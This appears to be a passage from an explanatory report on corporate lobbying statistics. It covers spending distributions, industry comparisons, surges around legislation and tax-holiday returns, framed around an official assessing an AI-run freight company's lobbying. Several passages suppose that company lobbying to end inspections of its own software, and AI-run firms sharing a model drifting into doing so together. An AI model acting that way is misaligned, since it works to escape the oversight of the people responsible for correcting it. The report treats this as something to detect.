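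The very largest spenders might still follow a separate power law, with a steeper slope than −0.36. *Employment-access constraints in the 15-minute city* (2026) reports a similar problem in data on the size of workplaces in US cities, where including small workplaces makes the fitted slope artificially shallow because one line has to fit both ordinary workplaces and the very largest ones.

The choice of curve matters a lot in practice. In a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Lincoln's mean of $1.92 million is 4.8 times the median of $0.40 million, so σ is about 1.8. A company two standard deviations above the median would spend about 35 times the median, or roughly $14 million a year. About 2.3% of lobbying companies should spend more than that, or about nine of the roughly 400 that lobby in an average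 year.

A power law with a slope of −0.36, starting from the same median, would put about 56 companies above $14 million. Lincoln's list of top spenders fits the lognormal better, since its ninth company, the utility PG&E, averaged about $14 million a year and its tenth, Altria, averaged $13.4 million. An observer using the power law would think a $14 million budget fairly ordinary, although only a handful of publicly listed companies have sustained one.

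But the threshold depends on the sample. The mean and median in Kerr and colleagues' study imply a σ of about 1.5, so a company two standard deviations above the median on a log scale would spend only about 18 times the median, or $3 million. The lognormal probably also fits small spenders less well, because companies round their figures and need not report the smallest amounts.

The average is a poor guide to a normal budget in any of these samples. With a σ of 1.8, about 81% of lobbying companies spend less than the average.

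### How spending rises with size

Company size explains some of the spread in these distributions. In Lincoln's sample, the companies that ever lobbied had average yearly sales of $8.7 billion and 27,000 employees, compared with $1.0 billion and 4,000 for those that never did. Size predicts whether a company lobbies (the extensive margin) better than it predicts how much a lobbying company spends (the intensive margin). Among companies that lobby, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between spending and sales, and 0.19 between spending and employment. Sales alone would therefore account for about 8% of the variation in spending (the correlation squared), and employment alone for about 4%. A few very large companies can dominate a correlation measured in dollars, so the correlation might be stronger in logarithms.

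Lincoln also measures how a company's lobbying changes as the company grows. An extra $1 million of yearly sales goes with an extra $48 of lobbying, an extra $1 million of assets with $71, and an extra 1,000 employees with about $7,700. These estimates hold taxes, profits, inventories and liabilities constant, and since those tend to grow with the company too, the full effect of growth could be larger. Even so, the amounts are small. If the freight company's sales had risen by $100 million, the sales estimate would predict less than $5,000 of extra lobbying, so growth would explain very little of a $200,000 rise.

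The companies in the same sample that lobbied spent, on average, more than $100 per $1 million of sales, over twice the $48 associated with each additional $1 million. Spending therefore seems to rise more slowly than sales. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) found the same by estimating elasticities. A 1% increase in revenue was associated with an increase in lobbying of less than 1%. They found no significant difference between the top firms in a sector and the rest.

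Comparing companies of different sizes by lobbying intensity, which is lobbying expenditure divided by a measure of size such as revenue, can therefore mislead. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and a typical company with $1 billion in revenue spends $200,000 on lobbying. A typical company with $10 billion would then spend about $632,000, because ten times the revenue goes with only 3.2 times the lobbying. Its intensity is $63 per $1 million of revenue, against $200 for the smaller company. An observer who took the larger company's intensity as the norm would expect the smaller one to spend $63,000 and would wrongly conclude that it was spending about three times the normal amount.

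Many individual companies also spend more or less on lobbying than their size would suggest. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms that spend the most on lobbying are among the 100 largest by revenue (McCarty and Shahshahani 2023). Apple has often had the highest revenue of the big technology companies since 2010, but from 2012 to 2017 it spent less on lobbying than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Facebook.

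Larger firms may lobby more, but lobbying may also make firms larger. *Is Lobbying Valuable*, a study of listed companies from 1998 to 2015, found that lobbying firms were already larger than others in the year they began, so lobbying cannot be the whole reason for their size. But *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018) estimates that a 10% increase in lobbying raises revenue by 3%. If that is right, a company that increased its revenue by lobbying would also increase the lobbying budget an observer expected of it. Using revenue from before the increase in lobbying would avoid most of this problem.

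### How much of a year's change is specific to the firm

The freight official wants to know whether the AI-run company doubled its spending because the whole industry was lobbying more. Lincoln's study seems to suggest that this is rarely the reason. For companies that lobbied in two consecutive years, it subtracts the industry's average spending growth that year from each company's own growth. The remaining differences contain 98% of the original variance, so knowing a company's industry and the year would barely improve a prediction of its spending growth.

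But the industries in this calculation are broad. Lincoln sorts companies into five groups, and manufacturing alone holds about 40% of them, so drug makers share an average with aircraft makers. The official US industry codes that Lincoln uses put freight companies in the same group as supermarkets. If a new trucking law led every freight company to double its lobbying, that group's average might barely change.

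Broad groups can even hide an industry effect completely. Suppose a group has equal numbers of drug makers and carmakers, and in one year every drug maker raises its spending by 50% while every carmaker cuts its spending by 50%. The group's average change is zero, so the calculation would label all the variation firm-specific, although industry explains all of it.

Rounding and name-matching errors also raise the figure by creating false jumps that count as firm-specific changes. Because the calculation averages over 17 years, an event that dominated one industry's lobbying for a single year would hardly affect the total.

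The 98% figure therefore does not rule out using a narrower peer group, the set of comparable organizations from which an observer computes a baseline. A fairer test would repeat the calculation with each group limited to one industry, such as trucking companies or drug makers. The finding also concerns changes in spending, not its level, so an observer could still use comparable companies to estimate how much a company of a given size usually spends.

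Even if the 98% figure held in narrow groups, the official would still have to look at the other freight companies to learn how large their firm-specific swings usually are.

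## How lobbying differs between industries

Before comparing the AI-run company with other freight companies, the official has to decide whether freight is the right industry to use, because a lobbying budget that is normal in one industry can be very unusual in another.

### The biggest spenders in the United States

Health care spends the most on federal lobbying. Drug makers, hospitals, nursing homes and health professionals together spent a record $868 million in 2025. Finance, insurance and real estate spent $711 million. The *2025 Annual Report* from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, lists these two sectors, along with communications and electronics, as the biggest spenders.

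Companies that make drugs and other health products accounted for slightly more than half of the health total. Their $457.3 million was also a record, and 17 drug companies spent more than a quarter of it, according to OpenSecrets' *Drug Companies Boosted Lobbying by 23 Percent Ahead of TrumpRX Launch* (2026). The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reports that this industry outspent every other in all but one quarter from 2010 to mid-2025. In the second quarter of 2025, it spent 38% more than the second-place electronics industry.

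The electronics industry, which includes Microsoft and Oracle, spent at least $226 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* (2026).

Energy and natural resources companies spent $435 million on lobbying in 2024 (Inside Climate News). Oil and gas companies spent over $153 million that year (Jonas, 2025, *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025*). Electric utilities spent $132 million and were on track for $150 million in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil*).

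Defence ranked below energy in the first half of 2025, although OpenSecrets lists it among the fastest-growing sectors that year. But four defence contractors, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and United Technologies, were among the top twenty lobbying organizations between 1999 and 2017, and together spent almost $1.2 billion.

Some of these figures cover broad sectors and others cover single industries, so comparing them directly can mislead. The finance, insurance and real estate sector outspent drug makers by more than $250 million in 2025, but it contains several industries. One of them, securities and investment, spent $195 million, less than half as much as drug makers.

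A sector's total lobbying spending also depends on how many organizations it contains. McCarty and Shahshahani sorted lobbying organizations into 20 sectors for 1999–2017. Mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction ranked ninth in total spending but first in spending per organization, at $4.8 million over the whole period. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked fifth in total spending but averaged only $0.8 million per organization.

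Finance came third in total, yet Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company, was the only financial organization ever to reach the yearly top ten. Part of the reason may be that financial companies often make the same request separately. A participant told McCarty and Shahshahani that several industry representatives had done so before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank banking law in 2010. Separate lobbying can make support look broader and win more of Congress's time.

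### The EU league table

Technology is the top-spending sector among the largest corporate lobbying organizations in Brussels. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which draws on a database the group runs with Corporate Europe Observatory, lists 173 companies and trade associations that each declared at least €1 million a year in lobbying spending as of May 11, 2026. Their combined total was €381.75 million, including €73 million from technology, €66.75 million from finance, €52 million from energy, and €46.5 million from chemicals and agribusiness.

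Technology spends the most in total because its organizations have larger average budgets. Its 23 entries average about €3.2 million, while the 37 from finance average €1.8 million. Among these large spenders, a budget of €2.5 million would be below average in technology but well above average in finance.

More than 8,250 companies and trade associations are on the EU register, and the €1 million cut-off leaves only about 2% of them in the table. LobbyControl put all EU lobbying spending at €1.3 billion in 2024, more than three times the table's total. The cut-off also favours industries with a few big spenders. If forty haulage companies each spent €900,000, their combined €36 million would exceed the €32.5 million that the table records for fifteen general business groups, but haulage would not appear in the table.

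LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory campaign for tighter lobbying rules, and the table reflects several of their judgements. They removed 16 entries that seemed implausibly high and added seven registrants from other categories that looked like trade associations. They used the bottom of each spending band, which may understate Meta's spending in particular because its band is "€10 million+". They assigned each organization to one industry based on its main work.

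The last of these choices can change industry totals substantially. CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, declared €12.29 million, and it lobbies heavily on energy because chemical plants use fossil fuels as a raw material and for power. LobbyControl counts it under chemicals. Counting it under energy instead would cut the chemicals total by about a quarter, to €34.2 million, and raise energy to €64.3 million, almost level with finance.

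The table is also a poor guide to normal growth. LobbyControl reports that the 173 organizations declared 49% more than in 2020, but it selected them because they spend heavily now. An organization that cut its budget from €2 million to €500,000 would be left out.

### Spending relative to sales

The industry that spends the most on lobbying can still spend little relative to its size. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, sorted 42 leading American energy companies and trade associations into four groups, placing each electric utility with its main energy source. The last column below shows each group's lobbying spending divided by its companies' sales.

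| Group | Lobbying, 2007–2008 | Sales | Lobbying per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | $160.6 million | $1,443.7 billion | $111 |
| Coal | $139.6 million | $71.7 billion | $1,947 |
| Nuclear | $70.7 million | $87.8 billion | $805 |
| Renewables | $30.4 million | $14.7 billion | $2,072 |

Oil and gas ranks first in total lobbying spending but last in spending per dollar of sales, and the reverse is true of renewables. Coal spent less than oil and gas in total, but more than 17 times as much per dollar of sales. The lobbying figures cover two years and the sales figures apparently only one, which inflates all four ratios but does not change their order. The lobbying figures also include trade associations, which have no sales of their own in the table.

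Part of the gap between coal and oil comes from company size, because lobbying tends to rise more slowly than sales. The seven oil and gas companies averaged $206 billion in sales, about 20 times the coal group's $10 billion. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier example, that size difference alone would make lobbying intensity about 4.5 times lower for the oil and gas companies. The actual gap is about 17.5 times, so coal would still be lobbying almost four times as heavily as expected for its size.

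### Why some industries lobby more

Coal companies had a lot at stake in Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang counted 538 separate energy policies in the bills of those years, including the regulation of mercury from coal-fired power plants. A company can also have a stake in rules for another industry. Kang left out a policy on competition between railroads because it regulated railroads, although it would have affected coal mines and the power plants that burn their coal.

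Heavily regulated companies sometimes have reason to support stricter rules. Suppose a new safety test would cost every freight company $1 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while one with $10 million would spend 10% and might have to close. The larger company might support the test to win the smaller one's customers. An AI-run company that asks for stricter regulation may likewise be acting out of ordinary self-interest.

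Some industries lobby the government because it is their main customer. The US Defense Department awarded $521 billion in contracts in fiscal 2025, or 64.5% of all federal procurement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Even if defence contractors had spent as much on lobbying as the whole energy sector did in 2024, that would have been only about 8 cents for every $100 of contracts. For drug makers, the government is both regulator and customer, since federal agencies approve their products and public health insurance pays for many of them.

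Concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate a market, affects which companies will pay for lobbying. Suppose a change in the licensing rules would be worth $10 million to the freight industry, and lobbying for it would cost $1 million. If two equal companies share the market, each gains $5 million and would pay the full cost of lobbying itself. If a thousand equal companies share it, each gains only $10,000, so none would pay the full cost. Each would rather let others pay, which economists call free-riding.

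A trade association can solve this problem by collecting dues. McCarty and Shahshahani note that associations attract members by offering members-only benefits, such as information, contacts and technical help. The biggest associations outspend any single company. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, spent $999 million between 1999 and 2017, more than twice as much as AT&T, the top-spending company.

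Industries differ sharply in how much they lobby through trade associations. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, examined American lobbying on trade policy from 1999 to 2001. Companies acting alone accounted for more than 90% of lobbying spending in 40% to 55% of industries, while associations accounted for more than 90% in another 15% to 20%.

Bombardini and Trebbi explain the difference partly by how easily customers can switch between products. Suppose a company makes ordinary steel bolts and wins a tariff on imports of its particular type. If it then raises its price, customers will buy a similar bolt from another American company. A tariff on every type of bolt would help it more, so bolt makers have a reason to lobby together. A company that makes a specialized medical scanner can profit from a tariff on that scanner alone.

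Consistent with this account, companies' own share of the lobbying was 18 to 27.5 percentage points higher in industries whose products have few close substitutes. These estimates describe an underlying tendency, and the difference in actual shares is smaller because a share must be between 0% and 100%. In *Political Cleavages within Industry*, Kim similarly argues that distinctive products lead companies to lobby individually, and finds that much of the variation in US tariffs is between similar products within the same industry.

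The evidence on concentration is less consistent. Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries with many small competitors do more of their lobbying through associations. McCarty and Shahshahani found no such pattern, and they doubt that associations are mainly coalitions of weak companies. The studies may not contradict each other, because Bombardini and Trebbi looked at one policy area in narrow industries, while McCarty and Shahshahani looked at all federal lobbying in broad sectors. The existence of many small freight companies is therefore not enough reason to assume that they lobby through an association.

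Large companies often use both routes. Williams, an American gas pipeline company, lists the part of its trade dues that went to lobbying in *2025 Trade Dues Attributable to Lobbying Activities* (2026). It paid $176,400 through the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, $135,000 through the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies from many industries, and smaller sums through state groups in Texas, Louisiana and Colorado. Fifteen of the organizations on the list received more than $700,000 in total. Some of this money supports requests that Williams shares with companies in other industries.

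If trucking services are largely interchangeable, Bombardini and Trebbi's theory predicts that freight companies will mostly lobby together. A large lobbying operation of its own would then be more unusual for an AI-run freight company than for an aircraft maker. But the theory concerns tariffs on goods, and a company seeking a licence may have to lobby alone even if its service is much like its competitors'.

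### How much companies vary within one industry

Lobbying spending varies widely even within a single industry. Kang found 559 energy companies and associations that lobbied the US government in 2007 or 2008. Their median spending over the two years was $160,000, but the mean was $1.09 million. The top tenth, or 55 organizations, spent $462.7 million, which was 76% of the total. They averaged $8.4 million each, while the other 504 averaged about $288,000.

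These figures closely match a lognormal distribution. The mean is 6.8 times the median, which implies that the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 2.0. In a lognormal distribution with that spread, the top tenth would account for about 75% of the spending, almost exactly what Kang found.

The spread in Kang's group is at least as wide as the 1.8 that Lincoln's figures imply for listed companies across all industries, though the comparison is imperfect because Kang's group includes trade associations and unlisted companies. In this distribution, about one in eight energy companies would spend at least ten times the industry's median, so the official needs to know a company's size and circumstances as well as its industry.

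Trade associations can distort these comparisons too. Eight of the 55 biggest spenders were associations, such as the American Petroleum Institute, and every energy company in the group belonged to at least one. Comparing a single company with all 559 organizations would therefore mean comparing it partly with groups that spend other companies' money.

### Which industry an AI-run company belongs to

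An AI-run freight company sells transport, but it might also own and develop the software that runs it, so the official could compare it with other freight companies or with software companies. Official statistics put companies that publish software under "information" and those that write it to order under "professional, scientific and technical services".

McCarty and Shahshahani's averages show how much this choice matters. At $400,000 a year, the freight company would spend $7.6 million over the 19 years they studied.

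| Sector | Average per lobbying organization, 1999–2017 | The freight company's $7.6 million compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation and warehousing | $2.5 million | 3 times |
| Information | $4.2 million | 1.8 times |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | $0.8 million | More than 9 times |

The averages understate what an active organization spends in a year, because many organizations lobbied for only part of the period. They are also not adjusted for company size. But the company's budget, which is the same in all three rows, looks moderately high in one and extreme in another.

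Even ordinary companies are hard to classify by industry. McCarty and Shahshahani took industry codes from a commercial database, but found that some were questionable and that some organizations had several. They checked and corrected the codes by hand for each year's top 100 spenders, who accounted for 42% of all spending. A freight company with a $400,000 lobbying budget would probably fall outside that group, so a mistake in its code could go unnoticed.

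Grouping all companies that rely on AI would not work well either. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lobbying has grown quickly, each spent about $3 million on it in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The freight company's $400,000 would look modest beside that, even though OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI systems and have no trucks to license. The lobbyist Nadeam Elshami told Bloomberg Government that AI had entered every sector of the economy, so companies that lobby about it may have little else in common.

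A better approach is to ask which rules affect the company. The freight company must follow the same trucking rules as its competitors, but it may also face AI rules that they do not. Suppose human-run freight companies of its size spend $300,000 a year lobbying on trucking issues, and companies in other industries that depend equally on AI spend $100,000 lobbying on AI rules. The freight company's $400,000 would then be the expected amount, even though it is a third more than its trucking competitors spend.

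However, the extra $100,000 could pay for the lobbying that most concerns an overseer, such as a campaign to end inspections of the company's software. As with the cigarette makers, the campaign would look normal if other AI-run companies were doing the same. The official would want to judge the lobbying about AI separately, but US lobbying reports give only one total for all issues, so the company would have to supply a breakdown by issue.

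## Surges in lobbying around legislation and other shocks

Companies lobby more when a rule changes or their market conditions worsen, so even a well-chosen peer group can mislead an official who looks at the wrong year. To recognize an ordinary surge, the official needs to know how large surges usually are, how quickly they build, how many companies join in and how long they last.

### The visa cut of 2004

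The clearest example is the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily, mostly in science and engineering. Congress raised the yearly limit on new visas from 65,000 to 195,000 through laws passed in 1998 and 2000, but the increase expired in 2004 and the limit fell back to 65,000. Employers had used less than half of the available visas in 2003, but they reached the limit every year from 2004 on.

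Kerr and colleagues studied this change because Congress had fixed its date years in advance. Companies usually lobby over a law while Congress is still writing it, so it is hard to tell whether the law prompted the lobbying or resulted from it.

One study followed 171 large American companies with many patents from 2001 to 2006. The share of these companies that lobbied on skilled immigration doubled from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004, or from about 10 companies to about 20. Half of the companies lobbying on the issue in 2004 had not done so the year before, but all of them had lobbied before. Among the 3,260 listed companies in the study's main sample, only Nike took up the issue in 2004–2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

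The companies that relied most on the visas reacted most strongly. Kerr and colleagues measured reliance by counting the applications each company filed with the Labor Department to hire H-1B workers. The cut raised a company's chance of lobbying on skilled immigration by about 2.5 percentage points more than it did for a company that filed half as many applications. A second measure, based on patents by inventors with Chinese or Indian names, gave similar results.

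The reaction was also narrow. Kerr and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 20 most common lobbying issues and found a statistically significant change in only two, immigration and product safety. They dismiss the product safety result as a coincidence, which is reasonable because 20 tests at the usual 5% level produce one false positive on average. Companies that relied on the visas did not become more likely to lobby in general.

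Kerr and colleagues counted the companies that reported lobbying on immigration, not the amount they spent. A company can add immigration to its report without increasing its total lobbying spending, so an official who tracked only total spending could miss a surge like this one.

Companies barely reacted in 2003, although a law passed in 2000 had set the date when the higher visa limit would expire. Kerr and colleagues think companies expected Congress to raise the limit again quickly. Congress had nearly doubled it soon after employers first reached it in 1997, and the Senate had passed the next increase by 96 votes to 1. This time Congress added only 20,000 visas, and the share of companies lobbying on the issue stayed high through 2006.

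### Competition from Chinese imports

Some shocks build up over years. Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi (2021), in *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, examined how American companies responded to the growth of Chinese imports between 1999 and 2017. They divided those years into five periods of three or four years each and followed 3,212 companies in 241 industries. In simplified form, they estimated

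change in ln(lobbying) = a + b × change in ln(imports)

where imports are those from China in the company's industry. A simple comparison could mislead in two ways. Growing American demand might raise both imports and lobbying, and successful lobbying might keep imports out. Bombardini and colleagues therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth that came from China's own expansion.

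They estimate b at 0.43. The logarithm of imports rose by 0.62 in an average period, so lobbying grew by a factor of e^(0.43 × 0.62), an increase of about 31%. Over three or four years, that is roughly 8% a year, far slower than the freight company's doubling.

But the typical lobbying company may not have increased its spending by 31%. Bombardini and colleagues used the logarithm of spending and entered $1 for companies that spent nothing, because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, one company that goes from nothing to $100,000 counts as much as about 17 companies that double their spending. Nearly two-thirds of the companies in the sample never lobbied, so a small number that started lobbying could account for much of the average increase.

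The increase came entirely from companies below their industry's average in size or productivity, while the leading companies showed no detectable change. Bombardini and colleagues suggest that leading companies can escape competition by developing new products, while weaker ones find it cheaper to ask the government for help. As the weakest go out of business, fewer companies remain to share the benefits of lobbying, so each is less tempted to let others pay for it. An official who compared a struggling freight company with the industry's leaders might therefore see its increased lobbying as unusual when it is common among weaker companies.

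Unlike the visa cut, import competition led companies to lobby on many subjects. *Lobbying or Innovation*, a related study by Cutinelli-Rendina, finds that companies increased their lobbying by about 35% per four-year period and did not focus the increase on trade policy. Subsidies and product standards can also help a company against foreign rivals. Steel producers' lobbying spending rose from $4.8 million in 2000 to $12.18 million in 2018, while their output hardly changed.

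### Tariffs and taxes in 2025

In 2025 lobbying surged across much of American business. Bombardini and colleagues put total federal lobbying spending at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year in the decade before their study. By 2025 it had reached about $5.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government, an increase of at least 50% before adjusting for inflation. An official who used spending from the 2010s as a baseline would flag many ordinary companies as suspicious.

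OpenSecrets puts the 2025 total at more than $5 billion. That is a rounded minimum, so the two counts may hardly differ. Any real gap could come from late or amended reports, or from differences in how well each count excludes lobbying firms' income that clients have already reported. For example, if an analyst who excluded all of that income got $5 billion, one who missed $300 million of it would get $5.3 billion.

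Tariffs were a major cause. The number of filings that mentioned trade rose by 42% from 2024, compared with 20% for taxes, 18% for manufacturing and 14% for defence. Companies also changed whom they lobbied. Bloomberg Government found the largest increases in filings that named the US Trade Representative, the vice president's office and the National Economic Council, which advises the president. These figures count filings, so a company that mentions trade for the first time adds one filing whether it spends $10,000 or $1 million on the subject.

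Many companies hired lobbyists with ties to the new administration. Ballard Partners, the best-known firm of such lobbyists, earned more than $88 million in 2025, up more than 350%, Bloomberg Government reported. Akin, an established firm with a large trade practice, grew by 15%. Hiring someone close to the president was common in 2025, though in another year it might look like a special bid for favour.

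Lobbying figures from 2025 show how three technology companies' quarterly spending changed around one major bill, the tax-and-spending law that President Trump signed on July 4. Congress did most of the drafting and voting between April and June. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter and $5.8 million in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). It spent $5.8 million again in the third. Amazon's spending fell from $4.5 million in the second quarter to $4.4 million in the third, while Google's rose from $3.2 million to $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

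None of the three companies shows a spike in the quarter when Congress wrote the law, although technology companies did lobby on the bill. Companies with large permanent lobbying operations may have moved their existing staff onto it, much as companies did after the visa cut. Hospitals and other organizations with more at stake in the bill might show a clearer rise.

Meta's spending also seems to vary by season. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, and about $6 million in the second, another drop after a high first quarter. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, but comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would help avoid mistaking a seasonal rise for unusual activity.

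### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying by companies that develop AI belongs in the human baseline because people run those companies. It has grown much faster than lobbying by the largest technology companies.

| Company | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $920,000 | $1.97 million | Up 114% |
| Nvidia | $620,000 | $1.25 million | Up 102% |
| OpenAI | Just over $600,000 | $1.2 million | Nearly doubled |
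| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million | Up 3% |

The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* and Stan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. A company that doubled its lobbying over this year would look normal beside the first three companies and very unusual beside Meta. The seven largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, spent a total of $21.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same as in the first quarter.

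Some of the growth reflects how recently the AI companies began lobbying. Anthropic started lobbying the federal government in 2023, according to Legis1. Its spending rose by more than 330% in 2025 but was still less than an eighth of Meta's. Kerr and colleagues found that ordinary companies also raise their lobbying budgets steeply in their first few years, so an official should compare a newcomer with other newcomers.

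Lobbying spending rose more sharply at Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI systems run on. It tripled from $620,000 to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. By early 2026 it had fallen to $1.3 million, about a third below the peak but still about twice the earlier level. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China around that time, a decision in which Nvidia had an obvious stake.

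The companies had several reasons to lobby more. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the watchdog group POGO, counts at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress. Stan points to the midterm elections and to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public. Other companies took an interest too, and lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, up 38% from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

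The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, thinks Anthropic spends its lobbying money mainly on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI mainly on copyright, energy and data centers. This is an informed guess, because neither company has to report how much it spends on each issue. If Hoefer is right, companies can increase their lobbying at the same time, and by similar amounts, for different reasons.

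### Why counts of the same quarter disagree

POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The 22% increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.42 million.

The lower figure fits the companies' own reports. Anthropic reported $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million for the second, a total of $3.53 million for the half-year. OpenAI reported $2.22 million over the same two quarters. Both totals match the Financial Times's figures from the public reports, as cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

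POGO's higher figure probably counts some fees twice, because it adds the reports of the companies' outside lobbying firms. The gap also appears over a longer period. POGO counts about $37 million since the start of 2024, or $29.5 million without the latest quarter. The companies' own totals for the same period are roughly $22.5 million.

Either count can serve as a baseline if an observer uses it throughout, but mixing them can distort the size of a surge. Combining one source's $4.42 million for the second quarter with POGO's $7.5 million for the third gives an increase of 70%, while POGO found 22%.

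Lobbying totals are also hard to compare when one source covers a subsidiary and another covers its parent. Digi.no reports about $6.5 million for Google in the first half of 2026, while Issue One's figures for its parent, Alphabet, add up to $9.4 million. Alphabet owns other companies that lobby, which may explain part of the difference.

### Telling a shared reaction from a lone one

| Episode | Size | Speed | Who reacted | Subject | Decay |
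|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa cut, 2004 | Share lobbying on the issue doubled | Within a year | Companies already lobbying | Immigration only | None by 2006 |
| Chinese imports, 1999–2017 | About 31% per period | Three to four years | Weaker companies in each industry | Many subjects | Not measured |
| Tariffs, 2025 | Filings on trade up 42% | Within a year | Companies in many industries | Trade | Too early to tell |
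| AI policy, 2025–2026 | Spending about doubled | A year; one quarter for Nvidia's peak | AI companies but not Meta | Varied by company | Partial at Nvidia |

The size and speed of a surge are weak signs of unusual activity, since ordinary companies have doubled their lobbying spending in a year and even tripled it in a quarter. The official learns more by checking whether other companies reacted to the same event. Even when some companies react, most may do nothing. After the visa cut, 88% of the companies in the smaller sample still did not lobby on skilled immigration.

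Only about 6% of those companies newly took up the issue in 2004. Suppose that human-run freight companies respond to a new licensing rule at the same rate, each deciding independently. If the official compares the AI-run company with 19 of them, there is a 31% chance (0.94^19) that none will respond. The AI-run company would then look like an outlier even though its behavior was normal. With 100 companies, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If the official cannot find that many, it would help to choose companies that the rule affects strongly and that already lobby, because they are the most likely to respond.

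The companies in this comparison should be human-run, because several AI-run freight companies that use the same model might drift in the same way and start lobbying against inspections in the same month.

The subject and date of lobbying can help connect it to an event. If the AI-run company starts lobbying on licence fees in the quarter when the agency proposes to raise them, the proposal is the obvious explanation. The official has more reason to ask why if the company starts lobbying against software inspections when nobody has proposed changing them. Neither the subject nor the date is decisive, because companies under pressure from imports lobbied on many subjects, and a company may lobby early to get a change onto the agenda.

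The official can learn little from spending that stays high after the event. Companies that have paid to set up a lobbying operation tend to keep it, and the problem that prompted the lobbying may remain, as it did when employers kept running out of visas.

A company can also have a good reason to lobby more that no competitor shares. Anthropic was in conflict with the Trump administration over AI regulation in late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and a company in that position might lobby more than its rivals. The freight official could find many such reasons in the agency's own files. If the agency fined the AI-run company in March or opened an investigation into its trucks, a rise in lobbying in April would need little further explanation.

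## Tax-savings studies and the 22,000 percent return

A company may also raise its lobbying budget because lobbying is profitable. If ordinary companies earn large returns on it, a big budget at the AI-run freight company needs less explanation. The best-known evidence comes from tax, where the benefit of a change in the law has an obvious dollar value. According to the Cato Institute, tax ranked among companies' top three lobbying issues by spending every year for a decade.

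Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for one tax break, a return of 22,000%. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio does not show how much of the gain the lobbying caused.

### The tax holiday of 2004

In the early 2000s, American companies could put off paying US tax on foreign profits by keeping the money abroad. When they brought it home, they paid the difference between the 35% US rate and the tax they had already paid to the foreign government (Center for Public Integrity, 2011). The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them exempt 85% of the profits they brought home during a single tax year. They paid the 35% rate on the remaining 15%, so the top rate on the total they brought home was 5.25%.

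Lobbying was only one reason the law passed. The World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began charging tariffs on American goods until Congress repealed it. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies competed to suggest uses for the money. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) notes that wartime deficits had left little room for corporate tax cuts before then. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, formed a coalition to ask for the holiday. Exporters with little money abroad instead lobbied for a tax break on American production, which the same law included.

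### Where the $220 comes from

In total, 843 companies brought home $312 billion, according to the University of Kansas's press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009). Alexander and colleagues found enough information in the annual reports of 476 of them, which accounted for $298 billion. They identified 93 that had lobbied for the lower rate. A blog post that reproduces the paper's introduction, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), gives the totals for these 93 companies. They brought home $208 billion, saved $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying:

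$62.5 billion ÷ $282.7 million ≈ 221

The tax holiday is useful to researchers because companies usually disclosed in audited financial statements how much money they brought home, and because it lasted only one tax year, so nobody had to forecast its value far into the future.

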